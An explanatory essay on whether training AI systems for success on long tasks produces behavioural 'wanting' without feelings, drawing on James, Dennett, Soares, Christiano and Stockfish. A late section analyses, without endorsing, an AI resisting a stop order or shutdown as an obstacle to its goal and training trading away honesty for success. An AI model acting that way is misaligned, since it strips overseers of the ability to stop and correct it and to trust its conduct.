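# Why training for success can produce goal-directed behaviour without humanlike feelings

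## What it means to say that a system wants something

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that brings about a particular outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People and other animals show it, and so do some machines, to varying degrees. Developers now build many AI systems by training them for success. They have a system attempt a task repeatedly, score the attempts, and adjust the system to make whatever scored well more likely. A number of researchers argue that this kind of training, on hard enough tasks, tends to produce goal-directed behaviour, and they often say that a system that behaves this way "wants" things. Their argument doesn't require the system to feel anything, but the word suggests that it does, so it needs to be defined first.

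Wanting, as people ordinarily use the word, has two sides that nearly always occur together. A thirsty woman feels an urge to drink. She also goes to the tap, finds it dry, and knocks at a neighbour's door. Wanting in the felt sense is the conscious experience of the urge. Wanting in the behavioural sense is only the pattern of action that others can observe.

### A fixed end and varying means

In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James (1890) compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card even though a short path around the edge would take them to the magnet. Romeo moves toward Juliet just as directly when nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall, he climbs it or finds a way around. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, and a frog,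 which explores until it finds the rim. He described what Romeo and the frog have in common as "the fixed end, the varying means".

James took this as the mark of a mind. In one of his own cases, physiologists put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and the frog wiped it off with its right foot. When they amputated that foot, the frog would often use the left one instead. Pflüger and Lewes inferred that the leg had moved for a purpose all along, but James declined to judge their reasoning. The frog certainly changed its means, but that doesn't settle whether a headless frog feels anything.

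More recent writers still define wanting by this pattern of behaviour, but they don't infer inner states from it. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (2023) paraphrases Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples. But if the blender spat out the oranges inside it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to speak of its goals, whatever mechanism produced the behaviour. Soares proposes to say that an AI system wants an outcome, "in the behaviorist sense", if it causes that outcome from many different starting setups and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about whether its internal states resemble those of a person who feels desire.

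The two marks, then, are reaching the same outcome from many starting points and finding new means after an obstacle. An obstacle is anything that makes the current way of reaching the outcome fail, such as a wall or a dry tap. A system's target is the outcome it actually steers toward, and persistence is continuing toward the same target after an obstacle, by other means if necessary. A ball in a smooth bowl shows why the first mark isn't enough. The ball always ends up at the bottom, wherever on the rim it is released. But if a ridge is in its way, it stops behind the ridge, like the filings behind the card.

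A rock rolling down a mountainside may not reach the bottom, because it stops in the first hollow deep enough to hold it. Which hollow that is depends on where the rock started. In *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would start to use the word "want" if a rolling object kept changing course to avoid the ravines and so made it all the way down.

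Their next case is a thermostat that turns on the heating below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. On starting points it does well. The house may begin the day at 50 degrees or at 90, and with working equipment the temperature still ends up in the same narrow band. On obstacles it does poorly. If the thermometer sticks at 67, the heater runs on and on while the room bakes, because nothing in the device registers that the usual remedy has stopped having its usual effect, and there is no other remedy for it to try. (The engineer who designed it did predict what a heater would do. That prediction, and the purpose behind it, belong to the engineer and not to the thermostat, just as the purposes of an animal need not match what evolution selected for.)

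A self-driving car's route planner has both marks, within limits. It can find a way to the destination from any address on its map, and it computes another route when a road is closed. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast a driver who has learned the street map with one who has memorised the turns for a single trip. On an ordinary day the two drive identically, but when a road is closed only the first can work out another route. The planner can only get around obstacles using its map and the options available to it. If the battery goes flat, it will not arrange a tow, whereas the blender in the story would have done something like that. Both marks are matters of degree, as Soares says, and a system can succeed from many starting points while overcoming very few obstacles.

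### Goals as a way of predicting

Anyone can say that a rock wants to reach the valley, so we need a rule for when it is warranted to say that something has goals. The best-known rule comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and is based on prediction. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance reasons from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will do what its maker designed it to do, which is how most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. They work out what information it ought to have, given its position, and what goals it ought to have, then expect it to do whatever best serves those goals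 in light of that information.

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and a piece of cheese at another. We can predict in a second that the mouse will go to the cheese, without knowing anything about its neurons or training. A physicist with unlimited patience could in principle reach the same answer from the physical stance, but no real person can. Attributing goals is useful in just those cases where predicting from the mechanism or the design can't be done in practice or takes far too much work. The paper's main example is a chess-playing computer so complex that its own designers can no longer predict its moves from the program.

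In 1971 Dennett claimed only that we can explain and predict a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not the system is conscious. Calling them "belief-analogues" instead, he said, would change none of the predictions. By 1981 he was arguing that any system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. Many philosophers object to that. The behavioural sense of wanting requires only the weaker 1971 claim.

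Even the weaker claim can seem to attribute wants too freely. Dennett applied the stance to thermostats, clams, apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and lightning, which his electrician described as always wanting the best way to ground. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a unity condition to deal with the thermostat. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all and only those episodes. Only "it wants food" unites them. One simple mechanical explanation already covers all of a thermostat's switchings, so "it wants the room at 65 degrees" adds nothing. Bennett's condition fits the grading above fairly well. The more varied the means by which a system reaches its target, the less likely a short mechanical explanation is to cover them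 all, and the more the goal helps to predict the system's behaviour.

### Desire as disposition, desire as pleasure

The behavioural sense resembles a common philosophical account of ordinary desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory among philosophers is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This simple version is too broad, because a woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter but doesn't desire to. Defenders such as Michael Smith therefore say that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Someone who wants a mango will go to the fridge, or the shop, or ask a friend, depending on which she thinks will work. This condition rules out stuttering in much the same way as the second mark, since stuttering doesn't involve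 trying alternative means. It also requires belief, which is awkward to attribute to a machine, but users of the behavioural sense can leave belief out and ask only whether the system changes its means when the old ones fail.

A rival theory holds that none of this amounts to desire, because to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson defends the theory by arguing that only a conscious being can have states that are about something, as desires always are, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states closest to desire. He also asks readers to imagine creatures that cannot act at all but still feel pleasure or displeasure at events. Such creatures seem to have desires, and if they do, desire cannot consist in action. Critics answer that satisfying a desire normally causes pleasure,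 so pleasure can't be the desire itself. Some experiments on rats also suggest that wanting and pleasure can occur separately in the brain.

If Strawson is right, a machine that felt nothing would have no desires, even if it found many ways around obstacles. But a theory of pleasure wouldn't help anyone predict whether the machine would get past a locked door, so the argument about training and goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree on what desire is.

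### The triviality objection

A more serious problem is that the behavioural sense of "want" might apply to everything. Any behaviour maximises some utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better). For example, it maximises the function that gives 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. By that standard, even a rock would count as wanting to stay where it is.

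The usual reply is that a goal of this kind predicts nothing, because nobody can specify it until the behaviour has been observed. By contrast, an observer who supposes that the mouse is trying to reach the cheese can predict which way it will go, and can do so again after someone moves the cheese. On this view, attributing a goal to a system is justified only if it helps predict what the system will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

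Their procedure begins with a guess about the goal, in the form of a utility function. By itself the guess predicts very little, because a system may pursue a goal brilliantly or clumsily. So for every level of average success that the situation allows, MacDermott and colleagues construct an imaginary player who reaches exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. Maximising it keeps out any assumption beyond the goal and the level of skill.) Where there is a single decision to make, these imaginary players all follow one formula:

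probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × expected utility of that choice)

The number β stands for skill. At zero, every choice is equally likely, and as β grows the best choice takes up nearly all the probability. The next step is to find the β that best predicts what the real system did, and to take the average, over its actual choices, of

log(probability under the goal hypothesis) − log(1 / number of choices available)

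The system's score is the sum of these differences over all the decisions in a task. It measures how much better the goal hypothesis predicts the behaviour than blind guessing does. The score is in nats if the logarithms are natural.

A player has four moves to choose from, one good and three equally bad. She picks the good move 90% of the time and divides the remaining 10% evenly among the others. The best-fitting β reproduces these frequencies exactly, so the average log-probability under the goal hypothesis is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.033, or about −0.43. Under random choice it is ln 0.25, or −1.39. Her score is the difference, 0.95 nats. A player who moves at random scores 0, and one who always picks the good move scores ln 4, or 1.39, the maximum with four options. A score of 0.95 nats means that a typical move is about 2.6 times as probable under the goal hypothesis as under random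 choice, and a run of ten such moves is more than 13,000 times as probable.

The maximum score depends on the number of options. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse chooses between left and right and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, which scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. Oddly, the measure treats systematic failure like systematic success. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, on the reasoning that such consistently bad performance isn't accidental either.

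The measure avoids the triviality objection only if the goal concerns something other than the system's own actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the utility function can range over the actions themselves, the trivial goal returns, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that every deterministic system is then perfectly goal-directed. They note that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little. The goal must also concern something the system can affect. A barometer's needle moves with the weather but can't change it, so it scores zero with respect to the weather.

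MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top and gusts that push the walker toward it. As they added more random steps to the walker's behaviour, the score fell toward zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the official goal fell even though the walker still behaved optimally, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of goal-directed behaviour. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the walker's behaviour, the score stayed high. The walker always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal covering only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the official one. Even in a simple simulation, the goal that best explains the behaviour can differ from the one in the instructions.

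The score has limits that bear on the two marks. It covers only the situations in which someone has observed the system, so the driver with the memorised turns and the driver with the map would get the same score unless someone also tested them with the road closed. A low score may mean only that the investigator picked the wrong target. The score is also measured against blind guessing rather than the best mechanical explanation, so a working thermostat would score close to the maximum on its few on-or-off decisions, even though Bennett's reason for not attributing goals to it would still hold.

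### The objection to the word

Some critics would accept that AI systems behave as if they had goals but still object to saying that they "want" anything. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow makes this objection in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argues that a computer follows instructions, and that people's inability to foresee the result of so many instructions is not evidence that it has desires. If an AI system seems goal-oriented, that is "a property of its training", and treating it as an agent "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". He also objects that the book's third chapter argues only that one can reason about AI as though it had wants, while in later chapters Yudkowsky and Soares "go all in" on preferences and self-interest.

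These writers disagree less about feelings than it appears. In *Learning to Want*, Yudkowsky and Soares use "wants" to mean that an AI will behave as though it wants things, whether or not it has human-style desires or feelings. Elsewhere in the same supplement, in *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, they answer "Probably not", but their definition doesn't depend on that opinion. They also warn there against the opposite of anthropomorphism, which they call mechanomorphism and describe as assuming that a thing made of mechanical parts must be rigid and blind. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky uses "aim" instead of "want", because talk of motivations and desires makes people picture machines that resent their makers, and because a chess program can aim at checkmate without desiring it as a person desires food.

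Fortnow's point about training is weaker. A route planner's detours are a property of its code, but they are still detours. Explanations by mechanism and by goal are also compatible. As Dennett observed, the same person can take the physical stance toward a computer to repair it, the design stance to redesign it and the intentional stance to play against it. The worry about drift is a good one, though. People used to saying that a system wants something may start to suppose that it would be glad to get it, or would resent whoever prevented it. Neither follows from the two marks, so either claim needs a separate argument.

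The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that an AI system would need something like a living body to care about its own survival. The parts of such a body depend on one another and on the outside world, and the body falls apart unless it keeps itself going. A chatbot's continued existence doesn't depend in this way on what it writes. Di Paolo may well be right about caring, but a system can pursue a goal without caring about it. A route planner, for example, finds a detour even though it has no stake in arriving.

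Saying that a system wants something in the behavioural sense leaves open whether it is conscious. A machine could show both marks of wanting whether or not it feels anything. A lack of behaviour does not rule out feeling either, since a person left unable to act by an injury may still want things in the felt sense.

### Training by reward

Engineers write the steering in a thermostat or a route planner by hand, whereas a neural network acquires its behaviour through training. The network is in effect a very large formula with many adjustable numbers. It takes in what the system observes, such as the position in a game or the text of a request, and produces what the system does. This rule from observations to actions is the system's policy. At the start the numbers are arbitrary and the actions are close to random. A training program lets the policy attempt a task and gives the attempt a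 score, which researchers call the reward. It then changes the numbers slightly, so that actions from high-scoring attempts become more likely in similar situations and actions from low-scoring attempts become less likely, and it repeats this a very large number of times. The word "reward" can mislead because it sounds like a treat, but the score determines the adjustment whether or not anything enjoys it. By the end, as Karnofsky puts it in his outline of the process, the system is good at the task and nobody really knows how or why. The procedure strengthens whatever scored well, without requiring the policy to have a target, let alone a particular one. Where memorised responses would earn as much reward as searching for a solution, the score does not favour searching.

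## Why success at long tasks calls for persistence

Whether training by reward produces goal-directed behaviour depends on what the training tasks require. The best-known argument that it does concerns long tasks, which have many dependent steps and take place in a setting that nobody can fully foresee. Suppose a water company asks an AI system to get a desalination plant built and running within three years. The system can write to suppliers, hire contractors, run simulations and pay bills. In the first year, the seabed survey turns out to be wrong, the pump manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the port authority changes its rules on intake pipes. If the plant still ends up producing water, something repeatedly brought the project back on course after setbacks like these.

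### The long-task argument

Soares argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that a system able to do this would want things in the behavioural sense. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the same case more briefly. Soares heads MIRI, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than people. The reasoning in both texts is roughly as follows.

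1. Long tasks run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. Nobody can write out in advance a plan that covers them all.
3. So a system that reliably finishes such tasks has to keep finding new ways to the same target as obstacles turn up.
4. Training for success makes whatever finishes the task more likely.
5. So training for success on long tasks favours systems that keep returning to a target.

The first premise is easy to accept for a building project. One commenter on Soares's post accepted the argument for tasks that events keep disrupting, but doubted it for pure design work. Designers also face surprises, such as failed calculations and parts that don't fit, but probably fewer than people working on a harbour do.

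If each of fifty steps could turn out in only two ways, a plan that covered every case would have 2^50 branches, about a quadrillion. Soares adds that the branches themselves would be hard to write. In a research project, the right response to a surprising experiment is often to rethink the theory, so anyone writing the plan in advance would have to do that rethinking for every surprise that might occur, including those that never do. It takes far less work to use something that can think when a surprise comes.

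MIRI in effect splits the third premise in two. The system needs skill at anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, and it needs a disposition to keep pursuing the objective without losing interest, as the chess engine Stockfish keeps trying to win. Skill alone isn't enough. For example, a brilliant contractor who learns that the pumps aren't coming might become fascinated by metallurgy and open a foundry, which takes resourcefulness but doesn't deliver any water.

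Soares says the link between long tasks and wanting seems to him almost a tautology, and MIRI calls long-term problem-solving "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". They have a point, since a system that reliably gets plants running despite bankruptcies and bad surveys already meets most of the definition of wanting in the behavioural sense. But read this way, the third premise covers only the outcome of the job, and only while the job lasts. It leaves open how the system achieves that outcome, whether it would pursue anything once the plant was running, and whether its target is exactly the one the company had in mind. Soares argues separately that the two targets probably wouldn't match exactly.

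The argument predicts that skill at long tasks and wanting should rise together. In 2023 Soares observed that language models were poor at long tasks and also did little that looked like wanting, and he called these "more-or-less the same fact". MIRI points to OpenAI's o1, a later model that plans at greater length and, by MIRI's account, acts more tenaciously. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* starts from the hypothesis that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks. The researchers built simple tests of these traits and compared the results with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems for AI systems to fix. One test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated with the SWE-bench scores at 0.95, and three other tests correlated at more than 0.8. The results are preliminary and would look much the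 same if better models were simply better at everything.

### The chance of finishing

Persistence matters more on longer tasks. Suppose the plant project has 50 steps, each with a 10% chance of meeting an obstacle. An agent that stops at the first obstacle finishes only if it meets none, which has a probability of 0.9^50, or 0.5%. An agent that gets past nine obstacles in ten has a 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, chance of failing at any given step, so it finishes with probability 0.99^50, or 61%. With only five steps, the first agent would finish 59% of the time and the second 95%.

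| Agent | 5 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 59% | 0.5% |
| Gets past nine in ten, but one time in five then drifts to another target | 87% | 24% |
| Gets past nine in ten and keeps its target | 95% | 61% |

The persistent agent succeeds 1.6 times as often as the one that stops on the short job, and more than a hundred times as often on the long one. The middle row of the table shows the contractor with the foundry, who has the skill without the steady disposition. His distractions reduce his successes only slightly on five steps, but by more than half on fifty. Even longer jobs require more persistence. An agent would have to get past 99 obstacles in 100 to finish 500 steps 61% of the time.

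These figures assume that obstacles occur independently and that a single unsolved one ruins the project. Neither is quite true of real projects. If obstacles cluster in a few projects, the agent that stops will do better than 0.5%, because more of its projects will meet none. The agent will also do better if a supervisor restarts stalled work, although the supervisor then supplies some of the persistence. The gap would shrink in both cases, but it would still grow with the length of the job.

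### One training update

The fourth premise concerns what training does with such a gap. Take a policy that can act in either of two ways, persisting or stopping, and let a single adjustable number θ determine how often it persists:

probability of persisting = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 the two are equally likely. The training program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the agent finishes and 0 if it doesn't, so on the 50-step project persisting earns 0.605 on average and stopping earns 0.005, a difference of 0.6. A standard training rule moves θ in the direction that increases the expected reward, by an amount equal to the step size times the slope. Here the slope is

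p × (1 − p) × difference in reward = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15

where p is the present probability of persisting. With a step size of 10, θ moves from 0 to 1.5, and the probability of persisting rises from 50% to about 82%. A second update of the same kind takes it to about 92%. (A step size of 10 exaggerates the change to make it easy to see, and real training has to estimate the difference in reward from a sample of attempts.)

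On a one-step job, the rewards would differ by only 0.09, and the same update would raise persistence to just 56%. On a 500-step job, it would hardly raise persistence, because even the persistent agent would finish less than 1% of the time, leaving almost no successes to learn from. So the pressure toward persistence is strongest on tasks long enough that an agent that stops will usually fail, but short enough that one that persists will often succeed. The calculation also depends on the policy already persisting some of the time, because training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs.

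However, the behaviour that got past the obstacles might only be a stock of rules, such as calling the next supplier on the list when one fails, or filing form B when a permit is late. In training, a policy whose rules deal with nine in ten obstacles will earn exactly as much reward as one that deals with the same share by working out, each time, how to get the plant running. Their results differ only later, in a setting where, say, half the obstacles are of new kinds. The rules then deal with only 45% of obstacles, and the rule-follower's chance of finishing 50 steps falls to about 6%. The policy that pursues the target stays near 61%, provided it is as good with new obstacles as with old ones.

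Soares would presumably answer that the world is too varied for any list of rules to cover. A rule general enough to cover everything, such as "when blocked, look for another way to get the plant running", already amounts to pursuing a target. That is a fair reply if the training tasks are so varied that narrow rules often fail to cover them, and if networks learn to pursue a target more easily than they learn a very long list of rules. The arithmetic can't show whether either condition holds, so the fifth step of the argument depends on evidence about what trained systems do.

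### What a capable agent has to learn

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals with several stages must have learned a model of its environment. This world model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state. An agent that relied entirely on learned reactions, without such a model, could not perform that well.

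The theorem is about a simplified world with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and doesn't change over time. The agent can reach every state from every other, and it always sees exactly which state it is in. Its behaviour contains no randomness. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals ("reach this state, then that one") or a choice between several such sequences, and the depth of the goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent is rational or that it has any particular design. They assume only that for every goal up to depth n it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would, where δ is its failure rate. Then an investigator who can only watch the agent's choices can recover any transition probability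 P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The longer the goals an agent can achieve, the more accurate its world model must be. For example, for an event with a probability of one half and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error in the world model is at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and at most about 0.011 if it can handle goals of depth 5,001.

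The proof gives the agent a choice between two wagers. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often a valve closes when the agent presses a switch. She gives the agent the goal of pressing the switch a hundred times and getting either at most k closures or more than k, and she requires a different first action for each alternative. An agent that succeeds as often as possible has to choose the more likely alternative, and its first action shows which one it chose. She then repeats the test with different values of k. If the agent switches alternatives at around k = 70, she can infer from its choices that the valve must close about 70% of the time.

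In a companion theorem, Richens and colleagues show that an agent that cares only about the next state can be optimal even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. The need for a world model therefore comes from goals with several stages, which fits the emphasis on long tasks. They also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the main theorem's assumption, but the recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents mastered goals with more stages.

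Real agents don't see everything, and many of them act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases and shows that it holds for agents with a narrower range of goals than the original required. For agents that act partly at random, the failure rate has to be below one half, and the investigator recovers a less accurate model than from a deterministic agent. Still, an agent can't use randomness to avoid learning how its environment works.

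But a world model isn't a goal. In the theorem, the investigator supplies every goal, so the result doesn't show what the agent would pursue, if anything, without one. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove only that the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem assumes persistence, since an agent that gave up at the first piece of bad luck wouldn't meet the standard of success. So the theorem supports the part of the third premise that concerns skill. An agent that succeeds at many long tasks must know a good deal about what its actions will lead to, but the theorem doesn't show that training would give it a goal of its own.

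An older argument uses coherence theorems to infer goals from competence. The long-task argument doesn't need these theorems and is probably stronger without them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Savage, proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as though it were maximising expected utility. Some writers on AI concluded that any capable agent would come to behave this way, because otherwise it would keep accepting avoidable losses. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where she started, with less money. The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised the triviality objection in 2018, arguing that the conclusion doesn't imply anything we would recognise as pursuing a goal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the theorems don't even show that agents who violate the axioms must lose. An agent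 that can't rank some pairs of options, for example, can avoid the losing trades by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Richens and colleagues add that one can fit beliefs and a utility function of Savage's kind to an agent that acts purely at random, which clearly hasn't learned anything.

### Wanting whatever the prompt asks for

The most serious objection to Soares came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, in the comments on the post. Suppose a system is good at answering the question "which action would best achieve X?" Its answers will take account of obstacles, and if someone connects it to tools and carries out its answers, X will often happen. By Soares's definition, the system wants X. But it will help just as readily with Y if asked. If people can change what a system wants by typing a different sentence, its wants don't put them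 in much danger, and Christiano pointed out that the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to do this. He thought Soares's post used "want" in two senses, establishing a weak one that already fitted the language models of 2023 and then drawing conclusions that needed a stronger one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that a system that wants what its prompt tells it to want still wants something. He agreed that such a system would be very safe if people could keep it that way. But Soares had claimed only that success at long tasks goes with wanting, not that the wanting would be hidden or uncontrollable. Kokotajlo wanted to settle that claim before asking whether people can see and control what capable systems want. Christiano answered that in that case it would be better just to show people language models pursuing goals and warn them that these agents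 were becoming more competent. Kokotajlo said this was almost exactly how he already explained the matter.

Kokotajlo is right about the word, since the behavioural sense applies regardless of who chose the target or how easily they could change it. But Christiano's complaint about the post is fair. Within a few paragraphs, Soares moves from a system that keeps returning to a target to one that treats people who try to shut it down as obstacles, and the two differ in how much control people have. The long-task argument, if sound, shows that the system building the desalination plant will pursue that target for as long as the job lasts, but not that it will pursue the same target, or anything related to it, once it has a new prompt.

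Christiano also offered a different explanation for lasting wants. He thought a system that earns high reward across many different situations is particularly likely to end up wanting the reward itself, or something that reliably accompanies it. If so, the variety of situations in training would matter more than the length of the tasks.

### The model and the system around it

This disagreement is partly about what counts as the system. A language-model agent consists of a language model, some tools and a program that runs the model in a loop until the task is done. On the plant project, the program might prompt the model every hour for the next step, carry out that step and report the result back to the model. The model on its own just answers a series of separate questions, but the whole system builds desalination plants and finds new pump suppliers when the old ones fail. A component can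 be only a tool even when the system around it pursues a goal, like a calculator inside a guided missile.

Soares had tried to rule out this escape before. If someone asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, for a complete plan to achieve something difficult, it may find none or run out of time and memory, which makes it useless for the task. Otherwise, its plan will involve running a reasoner that responds to events as they happen, or it will request a stream of observations and give out one step at a time. In the last two cases, he argued, we should worry about the reasoner or the sequence of steps, and calling the system an oracle doesn't protect us.

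Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that having a model work one step at a time might make a real difference, depending on how developers train it. Suppose they want an AI that can run six-month projects, but human raters see only one hour of its work at a time and score how sensible it seems for the long-term goal. Training then favours whatever looks good to the raters within that hour. The assembled system may finish the project while the model inside it aims for the raters' approval, if it aims at anything. Greenblatt compared this to a corporation, which can carry out long projects through employees who mostly want to satisfy their managers. Another commenter replied that such a company still depends on what people want, with goals passed down from one level to the next. Greenblatt agreed, but doubted that the goals at each level had to extend very far into the future.

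This matters for the fourth premise because an update strengthens whatever the score measures, and only in the part of the system being trained. If developers score the finished plant and use the score to adjust the model, the calculation above applies to the model, and the persistence will tend to end up there. If they score each hour of work instead, the persistence needn't end up in the model. Greenblatt conceded that systems might lose this advantage if developers trained heavily by reward and most of the agents' ability came to depend on that training. He also left open how much performance would be lost by scoring each hour. Some could be lost because a rater can't always tell within the hour which of two pump suppliers will still be in business next spring.

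### Forecasts from 2023

Several critics complained that the argument made no definite predictions. One of them posted forecasts for 1 December 2025 in the thread. The critic gave a 70% chance that AI systems would be able to write novels that blinded raters preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookshop. If so, the critic was 85% confident that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would be able to do it. Together these forecasts implied a chance of about 60% that AI would master one of Soares's own examples of a long task without acquiring general goals. The critic also predicted that by the same date someone would have offered a new defence of MIRI's views, and that a range of people still wouldn't have changed their minds.

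The third came true on any loose reading, since Yudkowsky and Soares published a book in 2025. The first two are harder to score. The first, about novels, requires a blinded trial against randomly chosen books, so general praise for AI fiction can't settle it. The second has no agreed test. Its author admitted not knowing how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept, and another commenter replied that this was nearly the whole disagreement.

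The same critic also expected most real-world agency to come from the program around the model, which would prompt it to plan, criticise its work and try again. That prediction looks weaker in hindsight. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, so the model does some of that planning and checking without an outer program prompting it.

### When an interruption is an obstacle

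Soares adds that a system very good at getting around obstacles may treat an attempt to stop it as another obstacle. In his words, "you're just another wrench". MIRI says people might interfere with the work, change the system's goal, or shut it down, and that each would make the system less likely to achieve its current goal. A system building a plant could therefore resist shutdown without any instinct for self-preservation, because the plant wouldn't get built if the system were shut down.

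The step holds only under certain conditions. Suppose that in the second year the water company finds a cheaper source and tells the system to stop. The order conflicts with the target if the target is a working plant, but not if it is a working plant unless the company says otherwise. The system must also recognise the order as a threat to the target and have a way to evade it, and evading it must serve the target better than complying would. Training affects all of these conditions. If the system sometimes received stop orders during training and got more reward by evading them, the updates strengthened evasion as they strengthened finding new suppliers. If evasion reduced its reward, the updates weakened it. If no stop orders came up, the system's response depends on how its training generalises.

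Some writers expect resistance for more general reasons, because staying in operation and gathering resources would help with almost any goal. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested this with decision theory by drawing an agent's desires at random from all possible desires and working out which choices they would make rational. He found no general tendency toward survival or acquiring resources, but he did find tendencies to keep one's present desires, to choose whatever leaves more choices open later, and to leave less to chance. For example, if an agent's only desire is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would just delay the delivery. He also notes that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing, as a billion dollars is for most people.

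Gallow's result supports MIRI's point about changes of goal better than its point about shutdown. But he sets aside the possibility that training for a task gives a system desires connected with that task, and developers don't draw desires at random. A system that has learned to finish three-year projects is more likely than one with random desires to have a goal that takes three years, and a shutdown matters much more for a three-year goal than for a milk delivery.

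In a review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepted the link between long tasks and wanting, but described three ways the danger might not follow. He thought the post should have discussed them.

The first is that a system can have several goals at once. It might aim to finish the plant and also to act honestly and helpfully, and if the second goal is strong enough, it will win whenever the two conflict, as it does in many people. By the arithmetic above, this needn't lower the success rate much. Suppose that two obstacles in every hundred have no honest way round them. An agent that gets past 88 in a hundred instead of 90 finishes the 50-step project 55% of the time instead of 61%. But training that rewards only finishing would remove the honesty to gain those six percentage points, so the developers would have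 to reward honesty too.

Byrnes's second possibility is that the want exists but doesn't extend to the dangerous cases. A system might be very inventive about pumps and permits yet, because of how its developers trained it, never treat deceiving its owners as a good option. Byrnes thought this could work in principle but was sceptical that it would in practice. The stock of rules favours safety here, since a system that persists only against familiar kinds of obstacle may not persist against an unfamiliar one, such as a stop order.

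His third was that people could decline to build systems that pursue long goals on their own. They could use AI only to answer questions, for instance, or keep a person in charge of each decision. MIRI notes that the leading companies are openly trying to build goal-directed systems because they are useful. A water company that took Byrnes's advice could still get its plant, but when the pump maker went bankrupt, one of the water company's employees would have to keep the project going.

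## Stockfish: pursuit of a win without any feeling for chess

Managers, contracts and software all help keep a building project on course, so it is hard to separate their effects. A chess program is easier to study because people can read its code. MIRI uses the chess engine Stockfish as its example of a system that already pursues a goal without humanlike desires or emotions. Volunteers develop Stockfish and give it away free. The latest version, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026. The Stockfish team said the previous version plays better than any human, even on old or low-end hardware.

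MIRI notes that Stockfish keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does, changes its plans at once when something blocks them, and looks ahead for obstacles and opportunities. A single search procedure produces all three behaviours.

### How the engine chooses a move

*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) divides chess programs into move generation, search and evaluation. Stockfish still has this structure. The move generator lists the legal moves in a position. The search tries those moves, then the replies to them, and so on. The evaluation uses a small neural network to score each position where the search stops. Scores are in units called pawns, and positive scores favour White. According to the Stockfish FAQ, a score of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.0 means a draw is nearly certain.

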